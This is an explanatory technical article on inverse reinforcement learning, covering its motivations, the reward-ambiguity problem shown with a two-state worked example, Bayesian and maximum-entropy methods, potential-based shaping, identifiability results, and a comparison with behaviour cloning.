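# Why infer reward functions from behaviour: animal learning, imperfectly specified goals, and opponents' objectives

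## The problem and the three reasons for studying it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a bee, a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot or an opponent. The observer looks for a reward function that makes sense of the agent's choices. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation, or each action in it, a number for how good it is for the agent. Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

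Biologists and psychologists want such reward functions because they cannot directly observe the aims of the creatures they study. Engineers want them because they would like machines to do things, such as driving well, that people recognise easily but struggle to define in a formula. Anyone who shares a road with another agent or competes against one benefits from knowing what that agent wants. In each case the observer already has a record of the behaviour, and a machine can often learn to imitate the behaviour passably from that record. Inferring the reward is therefore worthwhile only where it lets people explain, build or predict something they could not with the record or the imitation alone.

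### States, actions, rewards and values

Most work on IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made in sequence. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates it with a car merging onto a congested freeway, an example that contains every part of the model.

The states, $S$, are the situations the driver can be in, each defined by position on the ramp, speed and distance to the nearest car in the lane. The actions, $A$, are braking, holding speed and accelerating. The transition probabilities, $T(s'|s,a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, since the driver cannot be sure whether the other car will leave a gap. These chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function, $R(s,a)$, scores taking action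 $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule saying which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards:

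$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

In an invented example, the driver receives a reward of $-1$ for each second on the ramp, $10$ for reaching a safe place in the lane, and $-20$ for a near miss. The episode ends when the car reaches a safe place or has a near miss, and the discount factor is 0.9 per second. If the driver brakes, the car spends two seconds on the ramp and then certainly merges, for a value of $-1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2$. If the driver accelerates, the car spends one second on the ramp and then merges safely with probability 0.9 or has a near miss with probability 0.1, for a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times (9 - 2) = 5.3$, so this driver should brake.

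An optimal policy is one that reaches the highest possible value in every state. The highest value, $V^*$, obeys an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\right]$$

An agent does best by choosing the action that maximises the sum of its immediate reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. A good action may look bad at first, as braking does to a driver in a hurry, so an observer cannot infer rewards by considering each action separately.

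### From reward to behaviour, and back

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts with a reward and learns behaviour from it. A program tries actions, collects rewards and gradually moves towards a policy of higher value. Chess suits this method well. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward in chess is obvious (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and that programs have become better than any human player by repeatedly playing themselves.

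IRL works backwards from behaviour to rewards. Suppose an observer knows everything about the merging driver except the penalty $c$ that the driver assigns to a near miss. Accelerating is now worth $-1 + 0.9 \times (9 - 0.1c)$, which equals the 6.2 that braking is worth when $c$ is exactly 10. So if the driver brakes, $c$ must be at least 10, and if the driver accelerates, $c$ must be at most 10. Either action gives only a bound on $c$, because penalties of 11 and 1,000, for example, explain braking equally well. In general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

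Stated exactly, the observer has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, in short an MDP with the reward function missing. The observer also has a set of trajectories, each a sequence $(s_0,a_0), (s_1,a_1), \ldots$ of states the agent was in and actions it took there. The literature usually calls this agent the expert or the demonstrator, even when it is an animal with no intention of demonstrating anything. The observer seeks a reward function $R$ for which the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal:

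$$V^{\pi_E}_{R}(s) \ge V^{\pi}_{R}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

Ng and Russell first treated cases in which the observer knows the whole policy, and then what they called the more realistic case, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Arora and Doshi define the problem more loosely, as finding the reward that "best explains" the behaviour, which allows for demonstrators who are good but not perfect.

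Searching through every conceivable reward function is hopeless in a world of any size, so observers usually restrict the search to weighted sums of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Each $\phi_i$ measures one feature, and $w_i$ is its weight. In the merging example, the features are a second on the ramp, a place in the lane and a near miss, and their weights are −1, 10 and $-c$. The observer chooses the features and infers the weights from the data, which may not fully determine them. If the observer leaves out a feature that the demonstrator cares about, the inferred reward function cannot include it.

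These are substantial assumptions, and the example shows how much the inference can depend on one of them. The bound of 10 came from assuming that the driver, like the observer, puts the chance of a near miss at one in ten. If the driver instead believes it is one in five, accelerating is worth $6.2 - 0.18c$ to the driver. Braking is then the right choice for anyone who minds near misses at all, and no worse than accelerating for someone indifferent to them, so the observer learns almost nothing about $c$ from seeing the driver brake.

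Imitation learning avoids this assumption by learning the demonstrator's policy directly, as a mapping from states to actions. Rawat and Rust observe that it does not have to assume the actions are optimal or even sensible. Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward function because, in a line Rawat and Rust quote, it "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". The merging driver's reward can be described with three numbers, while the policy needs an entry for every combination of position, speed and gap.

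### Where the problem came from

Economists and control engineers had asked similar questions long before 1998. Economists who study revealed preference infer what people want from what they choose. Structural econometricians, who began using MDPs in the 1980s, estimate the preferences behind a sequence of choices to forecast how people would respond to a policy change. In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which objective a given controller could be optimal for, a problem now known as inverse optimal control.

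Ng and Russell gave two motives for IRL, although histories often list three as if they had been there from the start. According to Rawat and Rust, who quote the passage, one was the prospect that RL could supply "potential models for human and animal learning", and the other was the construction of an "intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain". Ng and Russell's abstract gives the same pair, as finding the reward that a "natural system" optimises and acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) also gave two motives, knowledge of the reward for its own sake and the learning of policies from experts. As late as 2017, Abbeel and Ng's encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* called the motivation "twofold".

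Predicting what other agents will do, whether they are partners or adversaries, later became another reason to study IRL. Arora and Doshi treat it as a separate category of application, alongside learning from an expert. But AI researchers were already studying how to infer an agent's goals from its actions around 1980, before IRL existed. They called this plan recognition, a name Abbeel and Ng give as a synonym for IRL.

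### The three reasons

The first reason to infer reward functions is to understand animal and human behaviour. Since the mid-1990s researchers have modelled foraging bees and singing birds as reinforcement learners. These models need a reward function, which can't be measured directly. The modeller can guess one, but the guess becomes less reliable when the animal has to trade several things off, because knowing that food, effort and danger all matter does not show how much each matters. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates those weights from behaviour. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) applied it to animals navigating a maze because most existing models dealt with much simpler tasks, such as choosing between two options. IRL is useful for studying people for the same reason, since their stated preferences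 may be missing or unreliable. The goal of this work is to find the reward itself, so a wrong reward is a failure even if it fits the behaviour.

Designers have a different difficulty, which is that they can recognise good behaviour but have only a rough idea of the reward function that would produce it. Rawat and Rust borrow two examples from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences, a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg. It is hard to say what reward either robot should maximise. For driving, the standard example, Abbeel and Ng list speed, following distance, lane preference, the frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb. They remark that engineers often spend considerable effort adjusting the reward until the optimal policy behaves as intended. Arora and Doshi try writing a reward for merging, with +1 for an action near the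 junction that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for one that drives them apart. This reward captures speed matching but leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and each omission requires another round of tuning.

With IRL, the designer demonstrates the desired behaviour, infers a reward function from it and trains a new agent on that reward. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. An incorrect reward matters less here than in the study of animals, because it does no harm as long as the trained agent behaves well wherever it has to work. This use is also limited in scope. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*,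 Parr (2024) asks what people optimise when they ride a bicycle, which is a good question for IRL, but doubts that the method makes obvious sense in finance, where costs and rewards are sums of money that can be counted directly.

The remaining reason is to predict the behaviour of agents that the observer must deal with but does not control. A car can merge better if it can infer whether the driver in the lane cares more about keeping speed or avoiding trouble. Arora and Doshi's examples include predicting taxi routes, anticipating pedestrians, and slipping past a perimeter patrol after learning the patrollers' preferences and route. If the patrol walks the same circuit every night, a log of its past movements may be enough to predict where it will go. An inferred reward becomes more useful when circumstances change, and the observer's own actions can change them. An MDP fits this situation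 poorly because it has a single decision-maker and treats everyone else's choices as part of the transition probabilities. Those probabilities are no longer fixed if the driver in the lane is also watching the merging car and adjusting to it.

| Reason | Who is observed | Attitude to the observer | What the inferred reward is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling animals and people | An animal in the wild or the laboratory; a person making everyday choices | Mostly ignores the observer | Explanation: the reward is the result |
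| Building agents from a rough idea of the goal | An expert at the task | Helps, if demonstrating on purpose; ignores, if the data are recordings of ordinary activity | Training a new agent |
| Foreseeing other agents' moves | Another driver, a partner, a patrol, an opponent | May help, ignore or resist | Prediction, and a plan that uses it |

The column on attitudes follows a distinction from plan recognition. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) with separating "keyhole" recognition, in which the observer watches an agent going about its business, from "intended" recognition, in which the agent acts in order to be understood. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adds "obstructed" recognition, in which the agent knows that someone is trying to work out its goal and deliberately makes this harder.

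Standard IRL fits the keyhole case best. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action only for the reward it brings, immediately or later. A teacher who exaggerates a movement to make it clear violates this assumption, as does a patrol that varies its route to mislead a watcher. An observer who misses this will infer that the teacher prefers large movements or that the patrol prefers longer routes.

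## How a reward is worked out from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Comparing two actions in one state gave the bound on the merging driver's near-miss penalty. Ng and Russell worked out how to make every such comparison at once. A world with two states is enough to show what their method can and can't recover.

The agent is always in one of two states, A or B. It has two actions, "stay", which keeps it where it is, and "move", which takes it to the other state. Both always work. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward depends only on which state the agent is in, so the observer is looking for two numbers, $R(A)$ and $R(B)$. The agent chooses "move" whenever it is in A and "stay" whenever it is in B. It seems to want to be in B, but it is harder to tell how much it wants this and whether B is really what it wants.

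### The condition for an optimal policy

Write the rewards as a list $R$ with one entry per state, and the values as a list $V$ in the same order. Let $a_1$ stand for whatever the agent's policy picks in each state (here "move" in A and "stay" in B), and let $a$ stand for some other choice. $P_{a_1}$ is a table of transition probabilities with one row per state, and each row gives the chances of landing in each state if the agent takes $a_1$ there. $P_a$ is the same table for the other choice. The agent collects its reward now and the discounted value of wherever it lands, so

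$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The inverse equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \ldots$, which gives the number of times the agent can expect to visit each state from now on, with later visits counting for less.

A policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by pressing a different button once and then returning to the policy. In symbols, $R + \gamma P_{a_1}V \ge R + \gamma P_a V$ in every state. The $R$ and the $\gamma$ cancel. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives the condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*:

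$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

From right to left, the formula takes the rewards, turns them into values, and compares the value of where $a_1$ leads with the value of where $a$ leads. For the agent heading for B, the pieces are

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - 0.9P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

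So A is worth $R(A) + 9R(B)$ and B is worth $10R(B)$. The condition requires B to be worth at least as much as A, and both of its rows reduce to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. This is all we can learn from perfectly optimal behaviour. An agent that finds B very slightly better than A presses the same buttons as one that finds it a thousand times better, so watching for longer doesn't show how much better the agent finds B.

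### The zero reward, and a rule for choosing

A reward of zero in every state also passes the test, since both sides of the inequality are then zero. Every policy earns the same total reward, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

This problem also arises in practice. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that laboratory animals often pursue a series of subgoals, so the same animal in the same place goes left at one time and right at another. If an observer looks for a single reward that makes all of this behaviour optimal, the calculation is likely to return zero everywhere. They therefore split the record where the goal changes and infer a separate reward for each stretch.

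Ng and Russell's own remedy was to add preferences about what a good answer looks like. In each state, take the margin by which the agent's action beats the next best one. Choose the reward that makes the sum of these margins as large as possible, subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for every unit of reward used, and cap the size of any single reward at $R_{max}$:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big]_s - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{max}$$

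The reward must still satisfy the optimality condition. The margin rules out the zero reward, because a reward that separates good actions from bad ones scores higher. The penalty favours simple solutions in which most states carry no reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that raising the penalty simplifies the estimated reward. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

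In the two-state world both margins equal $R(B) - R(A)$, so the observer maximises $2[R(B) - R(A)] - \lambda(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)$. If rewards are capped at 1 in absolute value, any penalty $\lambda$ below 2 gives $R(B) = 1$ and $R(A) = -1$, while any penalty above 2 makes both rewards zero again. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a threshold, and suggest setting the penalty just below it to get the simplest reward that isn't trivial.

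But the values 1 and −1 come from the cap that the observer picked, and a cap of 100 would have given 100 and −100. The agent's behaviour showed only which of the two states had the higher reward, so the rest came from the observer's preferences. Those preferences may still lead to a reward close to the true one. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid where they knew the true reward. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 is a perfect match up to scale, and a random reward would score around 0), and its optimal policy chose the right action in 94 per cent of the squares.

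### Learning from inconsistent choices

Real demonstrators aren't perfectly consistent, and this is useful. Suppose that the agent presses the button leading to B 88 per cent of the time, from either state, and the other button 12 per cent of the time. Under the optimality condition those lapses are a contradiction. Under softmax choice they are a measurement. Softmax choice is the assumption that an agent picks better actions more often, with odds that grow exponentially with their advantage:

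$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting in the same noisy way afterwards. The formula for $V$ replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoothed maximum.

Taking logarithms, the log-odds of one action over another are simply the difference between their $Q$s. Odds of 88 to 12 are about 7.3 to 1, whose logarithm is 2. The agent receives the reward for its present state whichever button it presses, so the difference in $Q$ is $\gamma[V(B) - V(A)]$. The same two states are within one press of both A and B, so being in B rather than A is better only by the difference in immediate reward, and $V(B) - V(A) = R(B) - R(A)$. Therefore

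$$0.9\,[R(B) - R(A)] = 2, \qquad R(B) - R(A) = \frac{2}{0.9} \approx 2.2$$

We now have a number instead of an inequality, but it is measured in units of choice noise. An agent that cares twice as much about B but chooses twice as erratically would produce the same record. The overall level of the rewards also stays unknown, because adding 5 to both rewards adds 50 to both values and changes no choice.

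Economists and machine learning researchers justify the formula differently. Rawat and Rust explain that, for economists, the agent may be choosing perfectly but based on factors the observer can't see, so its choices look random. Economists represent these factors by adding a random shock to each action's payoff. Machine learning researchers usually assume instead that the agent gets a bonus proportional to its policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy is. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with suitably scaled shocks the two explanations lead to the same equations and can't be distinguished using any record of states and actions. Either explanation can be wrong about a particular demonstrator, and people especially make systematic errors that softmax choice leaves out.

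**Bayesian IRL.** Ramachandran and Amir used softmax choice to compute a probability for every possible reward instead of picking one. The observer starts with a prior, $\Pr(R)$, which describes how plausible each reward was before any observation, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices:

$$\Pr(R \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; \Pr(R)\prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a)}}$$

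The number $\alpha$ represents how reliable the observer thinks the demonstrator is. $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the demonstrator behaves perfectly afterwards. This assumption differs slightly from the one above but gives the same answer in the two-state world. After 100 presses, 88 of them towards B, an observer with a flat prior and $\alpha = 1$ would put $R(B) - R(A)$ between roughly 1.5 and 2.9 with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 presses, the range would be a tenth as wide.

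The prior now expresses the observer's preferences among rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that keeps most rewards near zero for problems where few states matter, and one with peaks at low and high rewards for problems with a definite goal. They also prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior of the first kind (a Laplacian). Ng and Russell's preference for simple rewards therefore amounts to a belief that most rewards are near zero. In tests on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir simulated one agent that had stopped learning slightly too early and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates, which averaged over the probable rewards, were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's method. This is encouraging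 because neither agent chose its actions by softmax.

But the presses carry no information about the overall level of $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, so even after a million of them, the observer's belief about that level is the same as the prior.

**Maximum entropy IRL.** An observer can also work with feature totals, meaning how much of each feature the demonstrator accumulates along the way. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner who matches these totals will do about as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if nobody ever recovers the expert's reward, which is all that a designer training a driver may need. But many different policies can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories that has the highest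 entropy among those that match, because it assumes the least beyond the totals themselves. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with feature totals $f_i(\tau)$ is then

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i(\tau)\Big)$$

which is softmax choice applied to whole trajectories. The observer finds the weights by trial and correction. Guess some weights, work out the feature totals that an agent with those weights would produce, and adjust each weight in proportion to the gap:

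$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,\big(\text{demonstrator's total of feature } i - \text{model's total of feature } i\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In the two-state world, take one feature, a step spent in B, with weight $w$, and keep the discount factor. If the observer guesses $w = 1$, the model chooses B with log-odds of 0.9, or 71 per cent of the time. The demonstrator manages 88 per cent, so the weight must rise. At $w = 3$ the model is in B 94 per cent of the time and the weight must fall. The two agree at 2.2.

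Ziebart and colleagues used this approach to learn route preferences from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis, with features such as road type and number of lanes. They overstate the result when they write that it removes the ambiguity about reward functions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum entropy deals with the fact that many policies can explain a set of demonstrations, but not with the fact that many rewards can explain a policy. In the two-state world, the procedure produced a liking for B because the observer had chosen "being in B" as the feature. With the features "pressed 'move' in A" and "pressed 'stay' in B", it would have given each a weight of 2, matched the demonstrator's totals just as well, and described an agent with no interest in B.

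### The same choices from a different reward

There is a recipe for producing such a reward from any softmax policy. Give each action, in each state, the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$$

For the two-state agent, this reward is about −0.13 for the button that leads to B and −2.13 for the other. The exponentials of these numbers are the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so $V = 0$ solves the value equation in both states. The future is then worth the same wherever the agent goes, so $Q(s,a)$ equals $r(s,a)$. Softmax choice therefore reproduces the 88 and 12 per cent exactly, and no amount of data from this world could rule this reward out.

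We can call this the button reward and the earlier answer, in which B is worth 2.2 more than A, the place reward. Suppose the buttons swap functions, so that "move" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" takes it to the other state, and the agent knows about the change. An agent with the place reward still chooses B 88 per cent of the time, now by pressing "stay" in A and "move" in B. An agent with the button reward keeps pressing "move" in A and "stay" in B, which now both lead to A, so it ends up in A 88 per cent of the time.

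The button reward is the policy written out as a reward. An observer who infers it learns no more than they would by copying the behaviour, and it fails wherever a copy would. Some IRL methods do infer it. Fu and colleagues studied adversarial IRL, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from a learner's, while the learner is trained to fool the classifier. The observer then reads the reward off the final classifier. They proved that if nothing restricts the form of the reward, the reward at the optimum is exactly $\log \pi(a|s)$. They call this reward "entangled" because it mixes what the expert wants with how the training world works.

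### Potential-based shaping

The place reward and the button reward are two members of a large family. Take any reward $r$, assign an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, called its potential, and form

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

At each step, the agent gains the potential of the state it is leaving and loses the discounted potential of the state it can expect to enter. Over a whole trajectory, the $\gamma\Phi$ it loses on entering a state cancels with the $\Phi$ it gains on leaving, since that gain comes one step later and is discounted by $\gamma$. Only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent can't control where it starts, so the change affects none of its choices.

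We can start from the place reward, with $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 2.2$, and set $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = -2.2$. Being in B now earns nothing extra, since $2.2 - 2.2 = 0$, but an action that leads to B earns $0.9 \times 2.2 \approx 2$ from either state. The potential therefore moves the reward for being in B one step earlier, to the action that leads there. The result is the button reward with 2.13 added throughout.

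Ng, Harada and Russell described these transformations in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) because of their use in reward shaping, where a designer adds rewards for progress along the way so that a program learns faster. The designer needs to be sure that these additions don't change the optimal policy. They proved that additions built from a potential never do. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless the designer knows something more about the world. This is a problem for the observer in IRL, who can't detect from behaviour any change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy the same.

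With softmax choice the ambiguity has exact limits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can pick any list of values $v(s)$ at all, and that for each list exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Setting $v$ to zero gives the button reward. Every other reward that fits is a shaped version of it, with $v$ as the potential. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with showing the same result in 2002, in economic terms. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, with the proviso that rewards can also vary freely in situations the agent never reaches.

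Cao and colleagues also count how many numbers a policy leaves undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ undetermined, one for each state. In the two-state world, the reward has four numbers and the policy supplies two. One of the missing two is the overall level, which matters little. The other determines how much of the agent's preference is for being in B and how much is for pressing the button that goes there, and the forecast for the swapped buttons depends on that split.

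If the observer writes the shaped reward as 2 for landing in B, however the agent gets there, the agent still heads for B after the swap. The trouble comes from attaching the 2 to the button, which makes the reward depend on the old wiring. Fu and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A shaped reward that depends on states and actions was worked out with the old transition probabilities, and once those change, the terms no longer cancel.

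### What narrows the set

A reward is identifiable if the observed behaviour is enough to single it out. Watching one agent in one unchanging environment is not enough on its own, so an observer has to change the environment or make further assumptions.

The most direct approach is to watch the agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to fix the reward, up to a constant, if the agent has the same reward in both and the environments differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of potentials. The method fails if shaping some reward with one potential in the first environment and another potential in the second gives the same result. Swapping the buttons avoids this failure,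 and so does changing only the discount factor.

| Situation | Chance of choosing B under the place reward | Chance of choosing B under the button reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original buttons, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 88% | 88% |
| Buttons swapped, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 88% | 12% |
| Original buttons, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 75% | 88% |
| Original buttons, last press before a known end | 50% | 88% |

The last row relies on another result from Cao and colleagues. An observer can identify the reward without a second environment by watching how behaviour changes as a task nears its known end. This requires that the reward stay the same throughout and that the agent's actions lead to varied enough futures. For example, an agent that only wants to be in B has no reason to prefer either button on the last press, because the task ends before that press can affect its reward.

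*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several experts who share a reward, and gives separate results for two experts, for three, and for two who differ only in their discount factor. Meeting the condition in theory isn't enough in practice, because, as Cao and colleagues warn, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward when the environments are nearly alike. For example, if the discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.89, the place reward would imply that the agent's preference for B drops by about a quarter of a percentage point, and an observer would need tens of thousands of presses to notice it.

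Which environments the observer uses can matter as much as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that contain the same features in different layouts. Demonstrations in one grid narrow the possible rewards enough that the inferred reward works in both. Demonstrations in the other fit a wider range of rewards, including some that fail in the first grid, and even unlimited demonstrations there wouldn't rule those out.

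Economists usually have only one environment, since they can't rewire an industry to see what happens. They assume instead that they already know the reward for one action in every state. Kang's example is a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, in which the cost of a new engine is part of the model and doesn't have to be estimated. Given this anchor, the rest follows in three steps. The log-odds of every other action against the anchor give the differences in $Q$. The anchor's known reward and the frequency with which the agent chooses it give an equation with only the values in it, which has one solution:

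$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a_s)V(s') - \log \pi(a_s|s)$$

where $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$. Subtracting the discounted values from the $Q$s then leaves the rewards.

The choice of anchor affects forecasts even though any behaviour can still be made to fit, which is Kang's reason for calling the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction. Suppose that the place reward is correct, but an observer of the two-state agent assumes that pressing "stay" is worth zero in both states. The three steps then give a reward of 20 for pressing "move" in A and −20 for pressing it in B, as though the agent gained 20 on leaving for B and lost 20 on leaving B. This reproduces the 88 per cent perfectly. But if the buttons were swapped, so that "move" kept the agent where it was, an agent with this reward would go to A and press "move" over and over, collecting 20 each time. The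 anchor therefore has to be true, and the observer can't assume a reward is zero just because it is convenient.

The remaining option is to restrict the form of the reward. Letting it depend only on the state rules out the button reward, which gives different numbers to two actions in the same state. Fu and colleagues tested this on a random world of 16 states and four actions in which the agent earned a reward in only one state. Their method recovered the true reward when they made the reward depend only on the state, and a shaped one when they didn't. When they changed the transition probabilities, the restricted reward still led to the best possible policy, while the unrestricted one led to a policy only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

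Restricting the reward to depend only on the state isn't always enough to identify it. Suppose an agent always passes through a corridor on its way into a room, and the corridor leads nowhere else. Adding $c$ to the corridor's reward and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the room's cancels out, so behaviour can't distinguish the new reward from the original. Cao and colleagues show that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the world can't be divided up in this way. For adversarial IRL, Kang lists four requirements: a state-only reward, deterministic outcomes, a well-connected world that the data cover, and training that reaches its ideal end point. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

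An observer can partly check the assumption of a state-only reward. In the two-state world, it implies that the agent favours B equally strongly from both states, because the log-odds of choosing B are always $\gamma[V(B) - V(A)]$. If moving is tiring, so that the agent goes from A to B 80 per cent of the time but stays in B 93 per cent of the time, no state-only reward will fit, and the observer will know that something is missing. But if the agent cares only about which button it presses, and chooses B 88 per cent of the time from both states, a state-only reward will fit and the observer will wrongly conclude that the agent likes B.

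## What a reward tells us that a copy of the behaviour does not

The button reward matched an agent's choices perfectly but predicted nothing beyond what a copy of the agent's behaviour could predict. Yet the usual argument for inferring rewards is that they do better than copies. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase in 2004 and said that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition.

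The claims that a reward is shorter than a policy and that it transfers to new conditions need different evidence. If a reward is shorter, an observer should need fewer demonstrations to learn it than to learn the policy, even when the task stays the same. If a reward transfers, an agent trained on it should still behave well after the world or the agent's own body changes, which only a test that includes such a change can show. Robustness needs the same kind of test, since it also concerns conditions unlike those of the demonstration.

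### The case for copying

Often little changes, and then copying is hard to beat. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which trains a program to output the demonstrator's action for each recorded state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that cloning needs neither the transition probabilities nor a reward, and that it takes little computation. IRL has to find a reward and then let a learner practise in the environment. A robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), describes most IRL algorithms as a loop of two linked steps, so this work is repeated many times. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) puts the practice that RL needs at thousands or millions of steps.

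Copying behaviour also requires no assumptions about why the demonstrator acts as they do, so wrong assumptions can't affect the copy. For example, a copy of the merging driver would brake in the same places whatever the driver believed about near misses.

A copy can even predict how behaviour will respond to some changes. Rawat and Rust compare imitation learning to the branch of economics that summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. Such summaries can predict the response to a change if the record already contains enough variation of the same kind. For example, a copy trained on a driver's log that covers wet and dry roads can learn to handle both, but the log doesn't prepare it for a change that has no close precedent.

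Copying behaviour also scores well in tests. In the *Benchmark Summary* published by the developers of imitation, a software library for this kind of work, cloned policies for five simulated robots average 0.93 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The experts there are trained programs, and methods that copy programs well can do worse at copying people. Fu and colleagues compared their adversarial IRL method with GAIL, an adversarial method that learns only a policy, using 50 demonstrations for each. When training and testing conditions were the same, they found a negligible difference. IRL scored 1,239 on a four-legged robot against GAIL's 1,359, and 1,840 on a running robot against 1,643.

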